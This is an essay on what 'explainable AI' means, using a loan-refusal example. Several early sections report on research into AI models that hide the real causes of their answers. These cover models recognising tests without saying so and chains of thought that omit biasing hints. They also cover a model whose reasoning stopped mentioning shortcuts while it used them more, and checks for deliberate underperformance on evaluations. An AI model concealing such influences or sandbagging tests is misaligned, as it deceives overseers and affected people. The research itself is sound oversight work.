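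The new translation tools are meant to describe a model's activations in words, not only flag a problem. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two copies of a language model. The first turns a set of activations into text, the second turns the text back into activations, and training rewards the pair when the result resembles the original. While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases in which the text indicated that the model had recognised a test, although the model's own output didn't mention it. They checked their findings with independent methods.

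The checks matter because the training doesn't directly reward text that is faithful, or even readable. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code made of ordinary-looking sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares this problem with an older one, in which researchers judged a model's written reasoning by whether the answer was right. They judge these translations by whether the reconstruction is accurate, and neither test establishes that the text gives the reason for anything the model does.

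### Chain of thought as an explanation

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. For the loan, a model might list the missed payments, calculate that debts are half of income, compare both with the bank's policy and then recommend refusal. Unlike a reason written afterwards, each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts what comes next. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls such steps "pre-interpreted" because they are already in ordinary language, but points out that they are informative only about systems that use them to reach an answer. If the bank kept its old network for scoring and had a language model write up the results, the write-up would play no part in the decision.

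Even when a model writes out its reasoning before its answer, the answer may depend on something the reasoning leaves out. Researchers test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model's reasoning includes it. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the correct choice was always in the same position, such as B. The models often picked B for the next question, and their accuracy fell by up to 36%. Their reasoning never included the pattern and instead supported whichever answer they had chosen. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues put the supposed answer in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

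The broker's notes could have the same effect on the applicant's file. Suppose they include the remark "I would turn this one down", and the model recommends refusal only when that remark is present. If its reasoning mentions only missed payments, the applicant might prove that the payments weren't hers and still not learn about the broker's opinion.

Barez and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2025, conclude from such results that a chain of thought isn't an explanation unless someone has verified it. They set four conditions for a faithful one:

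- **Causal relevance:** the steps make a difference. If someone could change "three missed payments" to "none" in the reasoning and still get a refusal, that step was irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence:** the conclusion follows from the written reasoning and not from some other factor, such as the broker's remark.
- **Completeness:** the reasoning includes every critical cause, though not every calculation.
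- **Soundness:** the steps meet the appropriate standard, such as logic or the law.

Barez and colleagues write that the last condition, soundness, is not a strict requirement because a model can reason badly, but they then call the four conditions jointly necessary. A faithful record of bad reasoning would be the most useful explanation for the applicant, because it would show her what to challenge.

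Some failures are more serious or harder to detect than others. A model may calculate one side of a triangle as 16 and then use the correct length, 13, without mentioning the change. A reader can spot this inconsistency without access to the model. The addition example is harder to detect because the written method is coherent and gives the right answer. Researchers had to examine the model's internals to find that it had also used a shortcut. Barez and colleagues consider a chain that omits a shortcut incomplete but still useful if someone validates it, but they consider one that conceals a bias actively misleading.

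They also measured how much researchers rely on these texts. They took 1,000 recent papers that mention chain of thought in the abstract and had GPT-4o classify extracts from each. In 217 of them, including 14 of 35 in medical AI and 3 of 13 in law and finance, a central claim depended on the chain reflecting the model's internal computation. The law and finance group is too small to support much, and the classification relied on a language model, but the overall figure suggests that the assumption is common. The paper's recommendations are milder than its title. It says researchers should test faithfulness before they claim it, and can go on using chains of thought to communicate with users and monitor models.

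### What an omission proves

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests misclassify incomplete explanations as unfaithful. A network's computation is spread across many components, so any explanation short enough to read must leave things out. They ran the hint test on three small models and found, as is usual, that the reasoning didn't mention the hint in at least 80% of the cases where it changed the answer. They then applied other tests to the same cases.

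One test replaced the whole chain with three dots to see whether the answer changed, which would mean the chain had influenced it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% for one model with one type of hint. Another test altered the model's parameters to make it unlearn a single step. For that same model, at least half of the chains that the researchers could test this way contained a step that affected the answer. Many of these chains therefore influenced the answer, but this is a low standard, since one influential step doesn't make the rest of the chain accurate.

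Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. They generated 128 chains per question and estimated the probability that at least one of *k* attempts would mention it:

faithful@k = average over questions of [ 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k) ]

Here n is the number of chains that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mention the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. When the hint was an opinion attributed to a Stanford professor, the figure for one model was close to 0.9 at 16 attempts, while the other two stayed below 0.5. When the hint was in the prompt's metadata or marked by black squares, extra attempts made little difference. The researchers take the rise for the professor's hint as a sign that many of the omissions resulted from selecting what to mention.

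The measure is lenient, however, because a model that mentions a hint in only 13% of its attempts has an 89% chance of doing so at least once in 16. An engineer looking for hidden influences can generate and read 16 chains, but the applicant receives only one.

Their last argument is that a hint can work through the written reasoning without appearing in it. The broker's remark might lead the model to discuss the missed payments at length, which might then produce the refusal. The reasoning would be part of the real cause, so it would be wrong to dismiss it as an invention, but the applicant still wouldn't know about the remark. Zaman and Srivastava make a good case that an omission doesn't make a chain useless, and they don't claim that all chains are faithful. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can exaggerate the problem, but reply that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous.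 Someone contesting a decision can fairly demand a complete explanation, because the missing fact may be the one that matters.

### When training changes the reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts affect a model's written reasoning during training. Shortcuts here are ways of scoring well without doing the task properly. The model discussed shortcuts less, but unmentioned shortcuts became more common. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

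The bank could make the same mistake. If it penalised its model for citing the broker's opinions, the model's reasoning might omit them while its decisions still depended on them. Lipton warned of this danger in 2016.

Written reasoning may also be losing value even without such a penalty. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Most of the hint experiments used much older or smaller models, so their results may not apply to the strongest current ones.

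### Language models built to be read

Developers could also train language models whose workings are easier to follow. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). They forced most of a model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections, and then removed every part that a given task didn't need. The remaining circuit was sometimes small enough for a person to understand. One such circuit determines whether the model ends a piece of text in a Python program with a single or double quotation mark.

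At a given size, a model with more weights set to zero is easier to read but less capable. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than a large language model has. Understanding how a model closes a quotation is also much simpler than understanding how it judges a loan file.

Concept bottleneck language models apply the idea of named concepts from image models to text. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024), Sun and colleagues reported that such models classified text about as accurately as ordinary ones. Writing text is harder because a list of concepts can't capture all the information a sentence needs, so their text-writing version also has some unlabelled neurons, which remain opaque.

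In 2026, Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued more optimistically that researchers had misread the early evidence for superposition and that most neurons can be understood without a sparse autoencoder. When he first studied InceptionV1, an early image network, almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense. With architectural changes that engineers had introduced to help networks learn better, 99% to 100% of them did, at the same model size and with the same training data. If this holds for language models, better engineering can make them somewhat easier to understand even when that isn't its purpose.

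Goodfire has some evidence that it does. According to *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a type of language model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. testingthewaters also regrets that nobody outside the leading companies can check whether the findings apply to those companies' unpublished designs. Cammarata presents the idea as a working hypothesis. Even if every neuron had a clear label, one refusal might involve thousands of neurons and be as hard for a person to follow as one of Lipton's oversized decision trees.

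The bank could satisfy the design definition more simply by using the language model only to extract the missed payments, debts and income from the applicant's documents, and letting the points table decide. The applicant could check the extracted figures against her own records and redo the sum. The bank would miss anything else in the file, such as a letter explaining that she had been in hospital, unless a member of staff read it.

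### What the bank still owes

If the bank keeps the language model for the whole assessment and nobody can explain its recommendations faithfully, the governance definition still applies, because it concerns the organisation as well as the model. The EU's expert group had accepted audits and good records in such cases.

Some of the documentation has to come from the developer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report on the model, covers training, safeguards, monitoring after release and tests by independent organisations. It also covers whether the model recognised evaluations and deliberately underperformed, which would make good test results misleading. But a general report can't establish that the model is fit for lending. The bank would have to test that itself, for example by running the same files many times, changing applicants' names, and deleting brokers' remarks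 to see how often the recommendation changes.

The applicant also needs reasons, and the bank can give them if a loan officer makes the decision. The officer would check the records, apply a published lending policy and write down the grounds for refusal. Whatever the model computed, those grounds would explain the decision because the officer used them to make it. If the officer only signed what the model wrote, the stated grounds would be no more trustworthy than the model's own account. The bank would then also struggle to describe the procedure "actually applied", which the Court of Justice requires for automated decisions.

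Like the participants who priced flats for Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, a loan officer might catch more mistakes by making a provisional decision before reading the language model's assessment, since a page of confident prose is probably harder to disregard than a single number.

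## Studies of the research field and the case for several definitions, 2022 to 2026

By 2022 researchers were studying the disagreement over what explainable AI (XAI) means. Some counted what their colleagues published under the name, and others asked why the definitions had never converged. *Systematic Literature Review* (2025) collects 15 definitions from research on education alone, which variously describe XAI as a set of techniques, a field of study and an ability of machines.

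### What researchers publish

Counting papers on explainable AI requires a rule for which ones qualify. *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (2023) found that the most common definitions of the field often include papers that aren't presented as XAI. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, included only papers presented mainly as studies of model explainability. They searched abstracts from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024 for words such as "explainable" and "interpretable". They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the 617 papers that met their criterion and answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each.

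According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution. Only 11% gave a formal definition of interpretability or explainability. More than half (56%) tested faithfulness, but only 11% ran a study with human users. Lipton had asked researchers to state what an explanation is for. Doshi-Velez and Kim had asked them to test explanations on people, but seven years later few papers at these conferences did so.

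The researchers checked the language model by answering 25 randomly chosen questions themselves, and their answers matched the model's on 22. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 70% to 96%. Errors also distort estimates more when a feature is rare. If the model wrongly found a formal definition in one in ten of the papers that lacked one, nearly all of the 11% it counted as having one would be mistakes. If it instead missed half of the real definitions, the true figure would be 22%. In both cases most papers would lack a formal definition, so that finding is more reliable than the 11% figure.

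The choice of conferences also affects the count, since researchers in human-computer interaction run more user studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues repeated the count at a computer vision conference and a language-processing conference in 2025. Almost 20% of the relevant papers at each included a user study, and formal definitions were rarer, at 0% and 4%. User studies do not guarantee agreement on terms either. *Human-centered evaluation of explainable AI applications*, a review of such studies, still calls for precise definitions of what they measure, such as "understanding of the AI system".

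Half of the 617 papers behind Moshkovitz and colleagues' criticism of XAI seem to fall outside their own definition of it. The group, which includes Rudin, defines XAI as post-hoc methods and treats interpretable models as something else. The language model classed 50% of the papers as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, and only 25% as mainly about post-hoc explanations of black boxes. The totals combine both kinds, so they don't show whether papers on post-hoc methods define their aims more or less often than the rest.

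### What practitioners use explanations for

The same team surveyed researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Of the 43 who replied, nine had used only interpretable models, and the team left them out of its main results. The other 34 could choose several goals for explanations: 20 chose revealing patterns in data, 20 chose increasing trust, 18 chose debugging a model and only three (8.8%) chose complying with regulations.

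This suggests that legal duties had little to do with these projects. It is much weaker evidence about banks, because 24 of the 34 worked at universities and only six in industry.

Most respondents, 24 in all, had used feature attribution, and they named 16 different techniques. They more often chose a method because it was easy to use or popular than because rigorous research supported it. Fifteen respondents didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight hadn't checked whether theirs were correct. Even so, 26 thought explanations had helped at least moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who like explanations may have been more willing to answer, and that practitioners sometimes praise explanations they have misunderstood.

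Leaving out the nine users of interpretable models made only a modest difference. With them included, 51% of people rather than 44% thought explanations had helped significantly, and 42% rather than 44% didn't know how to check quality. All nine reported at least moderate help. None had used a numerical test of correctness, presumably because they had no separate explanation to compare with the model.

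### Whether the field absorbs criticism

Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025), in *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?*, analysed more than 16,000 publications for the CNIL, the French data protection authority. They found that terms such as "explainable AI" suddenly became more common from 2016 and gradually displaced "interpretability". They connect this with DARPA's programme, which is plausible, but the EU adopted the GDPR in the same year, and that could also have encouraged the new vocabulary.

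For its size, XAI also has at least five times as many literature reviews as comparable topics in computer science. The reviews sort methods by competing criteria, so they haven't produced an agreed structure. Berkouk and colleagues think the reviews mainly help outsiders, such as companies and regulators, find their way around the field.

Nearly 60 of the 100 most-cited XAI authors had published nothing on deep learning before they took up XAI. Only ten of the 100 most-cited AI authors appear in the XAI collection, and only one of them helped write any of its 100 most-cited publications.

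From this, Berkouk and colleagues hypothesize that XAI acts as a "shield" that protects the developers of the main AI systems from the most direct controversy. In their account, regulators, companies and the public want different things from explanations, and XAI researchers respond to each demand with more methods. This reassures people enough for the developers to continue, but the constant outside demands prevent XAI from developing shared foundations. Berkouk and colleagues present the idea as unconfirmed and stress that XAI researchers don't intend to provide this protection. A year earlier, in *The field of explainable AI* (2024), they had listed the social causes of the variety of methods as a question for future work.

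The figures fit the hypothesis but have other possible explanations. Deep learning became widespread only after 2012, so many experienced computer scientists who moved into XAI a few years later would have had no earlier publications on it. The 60% is hard to interpret without the same figure for another new field, such as the security of neural networks. There may be many reviews simply because many researchers came from medicine and law and needed an introduction.

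Research on fairness fits the hypothesis less well. Berkouk and colleagues point out that impossibility theorems shaped that field, whereas XAI researchers have largely carried on despite the ones in their own. But public criticism and legal demands also drive research on fairness, so they can't be enough on their own to keep a field unsettled.

A direct test would have to distinguish answering criticism from merely quieting it, because critics stop asking questions in both cases. Researchers could give officials files from invented banks and tell them to question any credit model that worried them. Some files would contain only accuracy figures, some would add a SHAP chart of the bank's model, and some would add a SHAP chart made from a different model. If officials asked fewer questions whenever they saw a chart, even a wrong one, that would support the hypothesis. If they noticed the wrong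 charts and questioned those banks harder, that would count against it.

Historians could test the hypothesis against company and government records. If it is right, companies invest in XAI after scandals or new laws, and regulators then cite explanations when they allow a system to stay in use. Cases in which an explanation stopped a system would count against it. In the experiment with wolves and huskies, fewer students trusted the bad classifier after they saw LIME's explanations. If that often happens inside companies, XAI hinders bad systems as well as helping others gain acceptance.

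The hypothesis also applies mainly to the methods definition, because Berkouk and colleagues hold that a deep network can only be explained after training. If criticism led a bank to replace its network with a points table, the critics would have changed the model itself. *The explainability of AI in the era of deep learning* (2025), the introduction to the CNIL series, goes too far in suggesting that no XAI technique has "sparked controversy". The randomisation tests of saliency maps and Rudin's attack on post-hoc explanations were both controversies about techniques.

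### Whether to settle on one definition

Ehsan and Riedl (2022), in *Social Construction of XAI*, see the variety of definitions as normal for a young field. They argue that a single definition is not yet feasible or desirable, and compare XAI to the bicycle. The first bicycles were designed without brakes because the young men who rode them enjoyed the danger. Other people wanted different things from a bicycle, and it took many years for features such as wheels of equal size to become standard, a process sociologists of technology call "closure".

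XAI researchers who work on language often treat an explanation as text that justifies an answer, while those who work on images may treat it as a saliency map. Ehsan and Riedl worry that settling on one definition early would have favoured developers and data scientists, the first users of XAI, and left less room for research on everyone else.

Ehsan and Riedl still limit what can count as explainability. In the 2024 version of the paper, they want each author to name the people concerned, state what those people need, and justify a conception of explainability that meets the need. They also think that researchers already share the goal of making an AI system's functioning or decisions understandable enough for people to take informed action. This goal is itself a loose definition, and it would rule out sending the refused applicant ten thousand parameters. Ehsan and Riedl therefore object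 more to a single detailed definition than to any common meaning.

By contrast, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on the field's open problems, describes unclear terms as an obstacle to progress. It favors defining them "once and for all" after comparing current usages and judging them by agreed criteria. Earlier surveys had already compared usages without producing agreement, and the criteria might be as hard to agree on as the definitions.

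The bicycle comparison is imperfect because cyclists could tell whether a new design was better to ride, so bad designs tended to disappear, whereas XAI has no equally clear sign of progress. Moshkovitz and colleagues draw a similar contrast with deep learning, where researchers also invented methods before they had a theory, but those methods visibly improved predictions. Without such a sign, an XAI technique could become standard because it is easy to install or because influential groups favor it. Berkouk and colleagues warn that researchers and businesses shape the idea of a good explanation long before regulators write it down, and people refused loans have little say at that stage.

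### Definitions tied to a purpose

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a middle course in which every paper defines its own aim precisely enough to show what it explains, to whom and for what use. They consider counterfactual explanations a good model because their aim is precise and anyone can check whether a method has achieved it. They criticize research that extracts "human-understandable concepts" from a network without defining a concept. They also ask for claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness that matches the aim, a real application, and an evaluation with people who do the real task.

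In the loan example, the bank could define an explanation as a letter that helps refused applicants find errors in their records. It could then recruit volunteers, add a false missed payment to some of their files, and check whether more of them found it with the new letter than with the old one. A letter meant to help people qualify next time would need a different test, such as counting how many people who followed its advice were later approved.

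Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, similarly hold that the requirements for an explanation depend on its function, what the audience knows and what information is available. They warn that XAI could lead people to trust a system without showing that the system deserves it.

That warning also shows the limit of tying definitions to purposes, because somebody has to choose the purpose. Moshkovitz and colleagues reject "helps trust" as too vague, but the bank could make it precise by promising that the letter will cut complaints by a fifth. That aim is measurable, but a misleading letter might achieve it. A stated purpose makes an explanation testable but doesn't give the applicant a right to one. The Court of Justice supplied that right when it ruled that the explanation must let a customer understand and challenge the decision.

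### Explanations as causal claims

Karimi (2026), in "Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise", argues that methods give conflicting results because researchers have neglected the standard for judging them, which is the causal model of whatever the question is about. The question may be about the data, such as why most successful applicants are male, about how a model works, or about a particular decision, such as how a rejected applicant could get it reversed.

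A structural causal model has four parts:

M = ⟨U, V, F, P(U)⟩

V contains the variables the model accounts for, and F contains an equation for each of them, which calculates the variable from its direct causes. U contains outside factors that the model takes as given, and P(U) is their probability distribution.

The bank's letter told the applicant that she would have been approved with debts of 13,500 instead of 22,500. Suppose a causal model also includes her savings, and an equation by which she misses another payment if she repays more than she has saved. It answers the question "What if I repay 9,000?" in three steps:

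1. **Abduction:** use the known facts to infer the outside factors. Her bank statements show savings of 4,000.
2. **Action:** set her debts to 13,500.
3. **Prediction:** recalculate everything that depends on them. The repayment exceeds her savings, so she misses a fourth payment, and the network gives her perhaps 0.43 instead of 0.50.

The letter described the network accurately, but it would have misled her about what to do. This is a good argument for using causal models whenever an explanation is meant to guide action.

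Karimi's general claim is stronger. He proves that the true causal model is sufficient to answer six basic kinds of question, and that any other model answers at least one kind incorrectly. Both proofs depend heavily on how he sets up the problem. He calls an answer accurate and complete only if it matches the true model, so it is unsurprising that the true model is sufficient. The second proof assumes that any two different models give different answers to at least one of the six kinds of question, so a false model must differ from the true one on at least one kind, where it is wrong by definition.

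Karimi denies that this is circular and describes the true model as an ideal that researchers can approximate but rarely reach, like the best possible classifier. The true model makes sense as a target, but the theorem doesn't show that the applicant needs it for her own question. A model that was wrong about why most successful applicants are male could still be right about her savings.

Causal accuracy also doesn't make an explanation understandable. The bank already has a complete causal model of the network itself, because the network's parameters determine the effect of every possible change to the inputs. Karimi accepts that even a perfect model of such details is unhelpful until someone translates it into concepts the audience uses. He also allows that correlations may be enough for spotting patterns or biases, and that the user's aim determines how much causal detail is needed. In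 practice, his position is close to that of Moshkovitz and colleagues, with a stricter standard for explanations that people act on.

### A case for leaving XAI behind

Karimi also co-wrote *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, a 49-author paper led by Saleh Afroogh that recommends moving on from XAI altogether. The paper covers only post-hoc explanations of complex models and leaves out interpretable models and broader, human-centred ideas of XAI. Afroogh and colleagues take users' trust as the main goal and cite DARPA for this, although DARPA's programme included interpretable models.

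They define XAI as explaining a black box through a second, approximate model or through measures of each variable's importance. This definition includes Rudin's point about perfect explanations, so the second model is always "either unfaithful, or its faithfulness is unknown".

They develop this into what they call a paradox. Let M₁ be the black box and M₂ the model that explains it:

- If M₂ matches M₁ completely, M₁ has become interpretable and XAI is unnecessary.
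- If M₂ doesn't match completely, a third model has to explain how M₂ relates to M₁. The same problem then arises for the third model, and so on without end.

The first half of the objection describes a success, because researchers who made a network fully understandable would have done what XAI set out to do. It counts as failure only because the definition reserves "XAI" for models that stay opaque. The second half assumes that every gap between two models needs a further explanation, but measuring the gap may be enough. The bank could report how often its network and a stand-in disagree. The two might still agree for different reasons, so the objection partly holds for stand-ins. It doesn't apply to a counterfactual, such as the statement that the applicant would have scored 0.52 with one missed payment, because a counterfactual needs no second model.

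Their empirical evidence would matter under any definition that expects explanations to help people. In one study they cite, 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure, and a biased AI that explained its answers lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points. The explanations failed as a safeguard because they didn't help the clinicians recognise the bias, but the drop in accuracy alone doesn't show whether the explanations added to the harm done by the biased advice. In other experiments they cite, people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones.

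The recommendation to move beyond XAI is where the narrow definition does most of the work. Afroogh and colleagues propose four replacements:

| Replacement | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Interactive AI | Experts test and certify a system's outputs, with review panels and audit trails |
| AI epistemology | Research on when an AI system's output counts as scientific knowledge |
| User-sensible AI | Professionals pass on verified outputs in a form that suits each group of users |
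| Model-centred interpretability | Decision trees, concept bottleneck models, mechanistic interpretability, and tools such as LIME and SHAP for developers |

Most of what the proposal in the last row would keep counts as explainable AI under the methods or design definition, and the certification and audits in the first row resemble governance measures. Someone who used the term broadly could accept nearly all of these proposals and call them reforms of XAI. The main change is that companies would stop offering the public approximate explanations as reasons to trust a system.

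Afroogh and colleagues defend this change by comparing AI with paracetamol, which doctors have used safely for decades without fully understanding how it works. The comparison suits systems whose results experts can check, but it fits the refused applicant less well, because tests of average performance wouldn't reveal an error in her file. An expert who verified her refusal individually would have to find out which facts the network had used, and the applicant could reasonably ask to see them. Afroogh and colleagues expect expert verification to cause delays, and they worry about professional gatekeeping and a new divide between people with and without access to certified experts.

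### What each definition settles in advance

The other definitions of explainable AI also decide some questions before anyone collects evidence:

| Definition | True by definition | Needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Methods, as Afroogh and colleagues narrow it | No XAI explanation is known to be completely faithful | Whether a particular explanation misleads people |
| Methods, as Das and Rad state it | Every input feature can get a relevance number | Whether the numbers are faithful or useful |
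| Design | The explanation matches the model | Whether the model is accurate enough, and whether people use it well |
| Governance | An organisation can succeed with a model nobody can follow | Whether people get wrong decisions reversed |

The design definition makes "explainable AI is faithful" true by definition, just as Afroogh and colleagues' definition does for "XAI is unfaithful". Rudin's case for points tables also depends on her evidence about accuracy. The design definition doesn't guarantee that people benefit, as the experiment with New York flats showed.

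The governance definition is useful for opaque systems, but it also lets a bank call its AI explainable when nobody can explain a single score. Whether the claim means anything depends on what happens to people who object. An evaluator would need to count how many refused applicants appealed and how many refusals the bank reversed, then check a sample of the remaining refusals for unnoticed errors.
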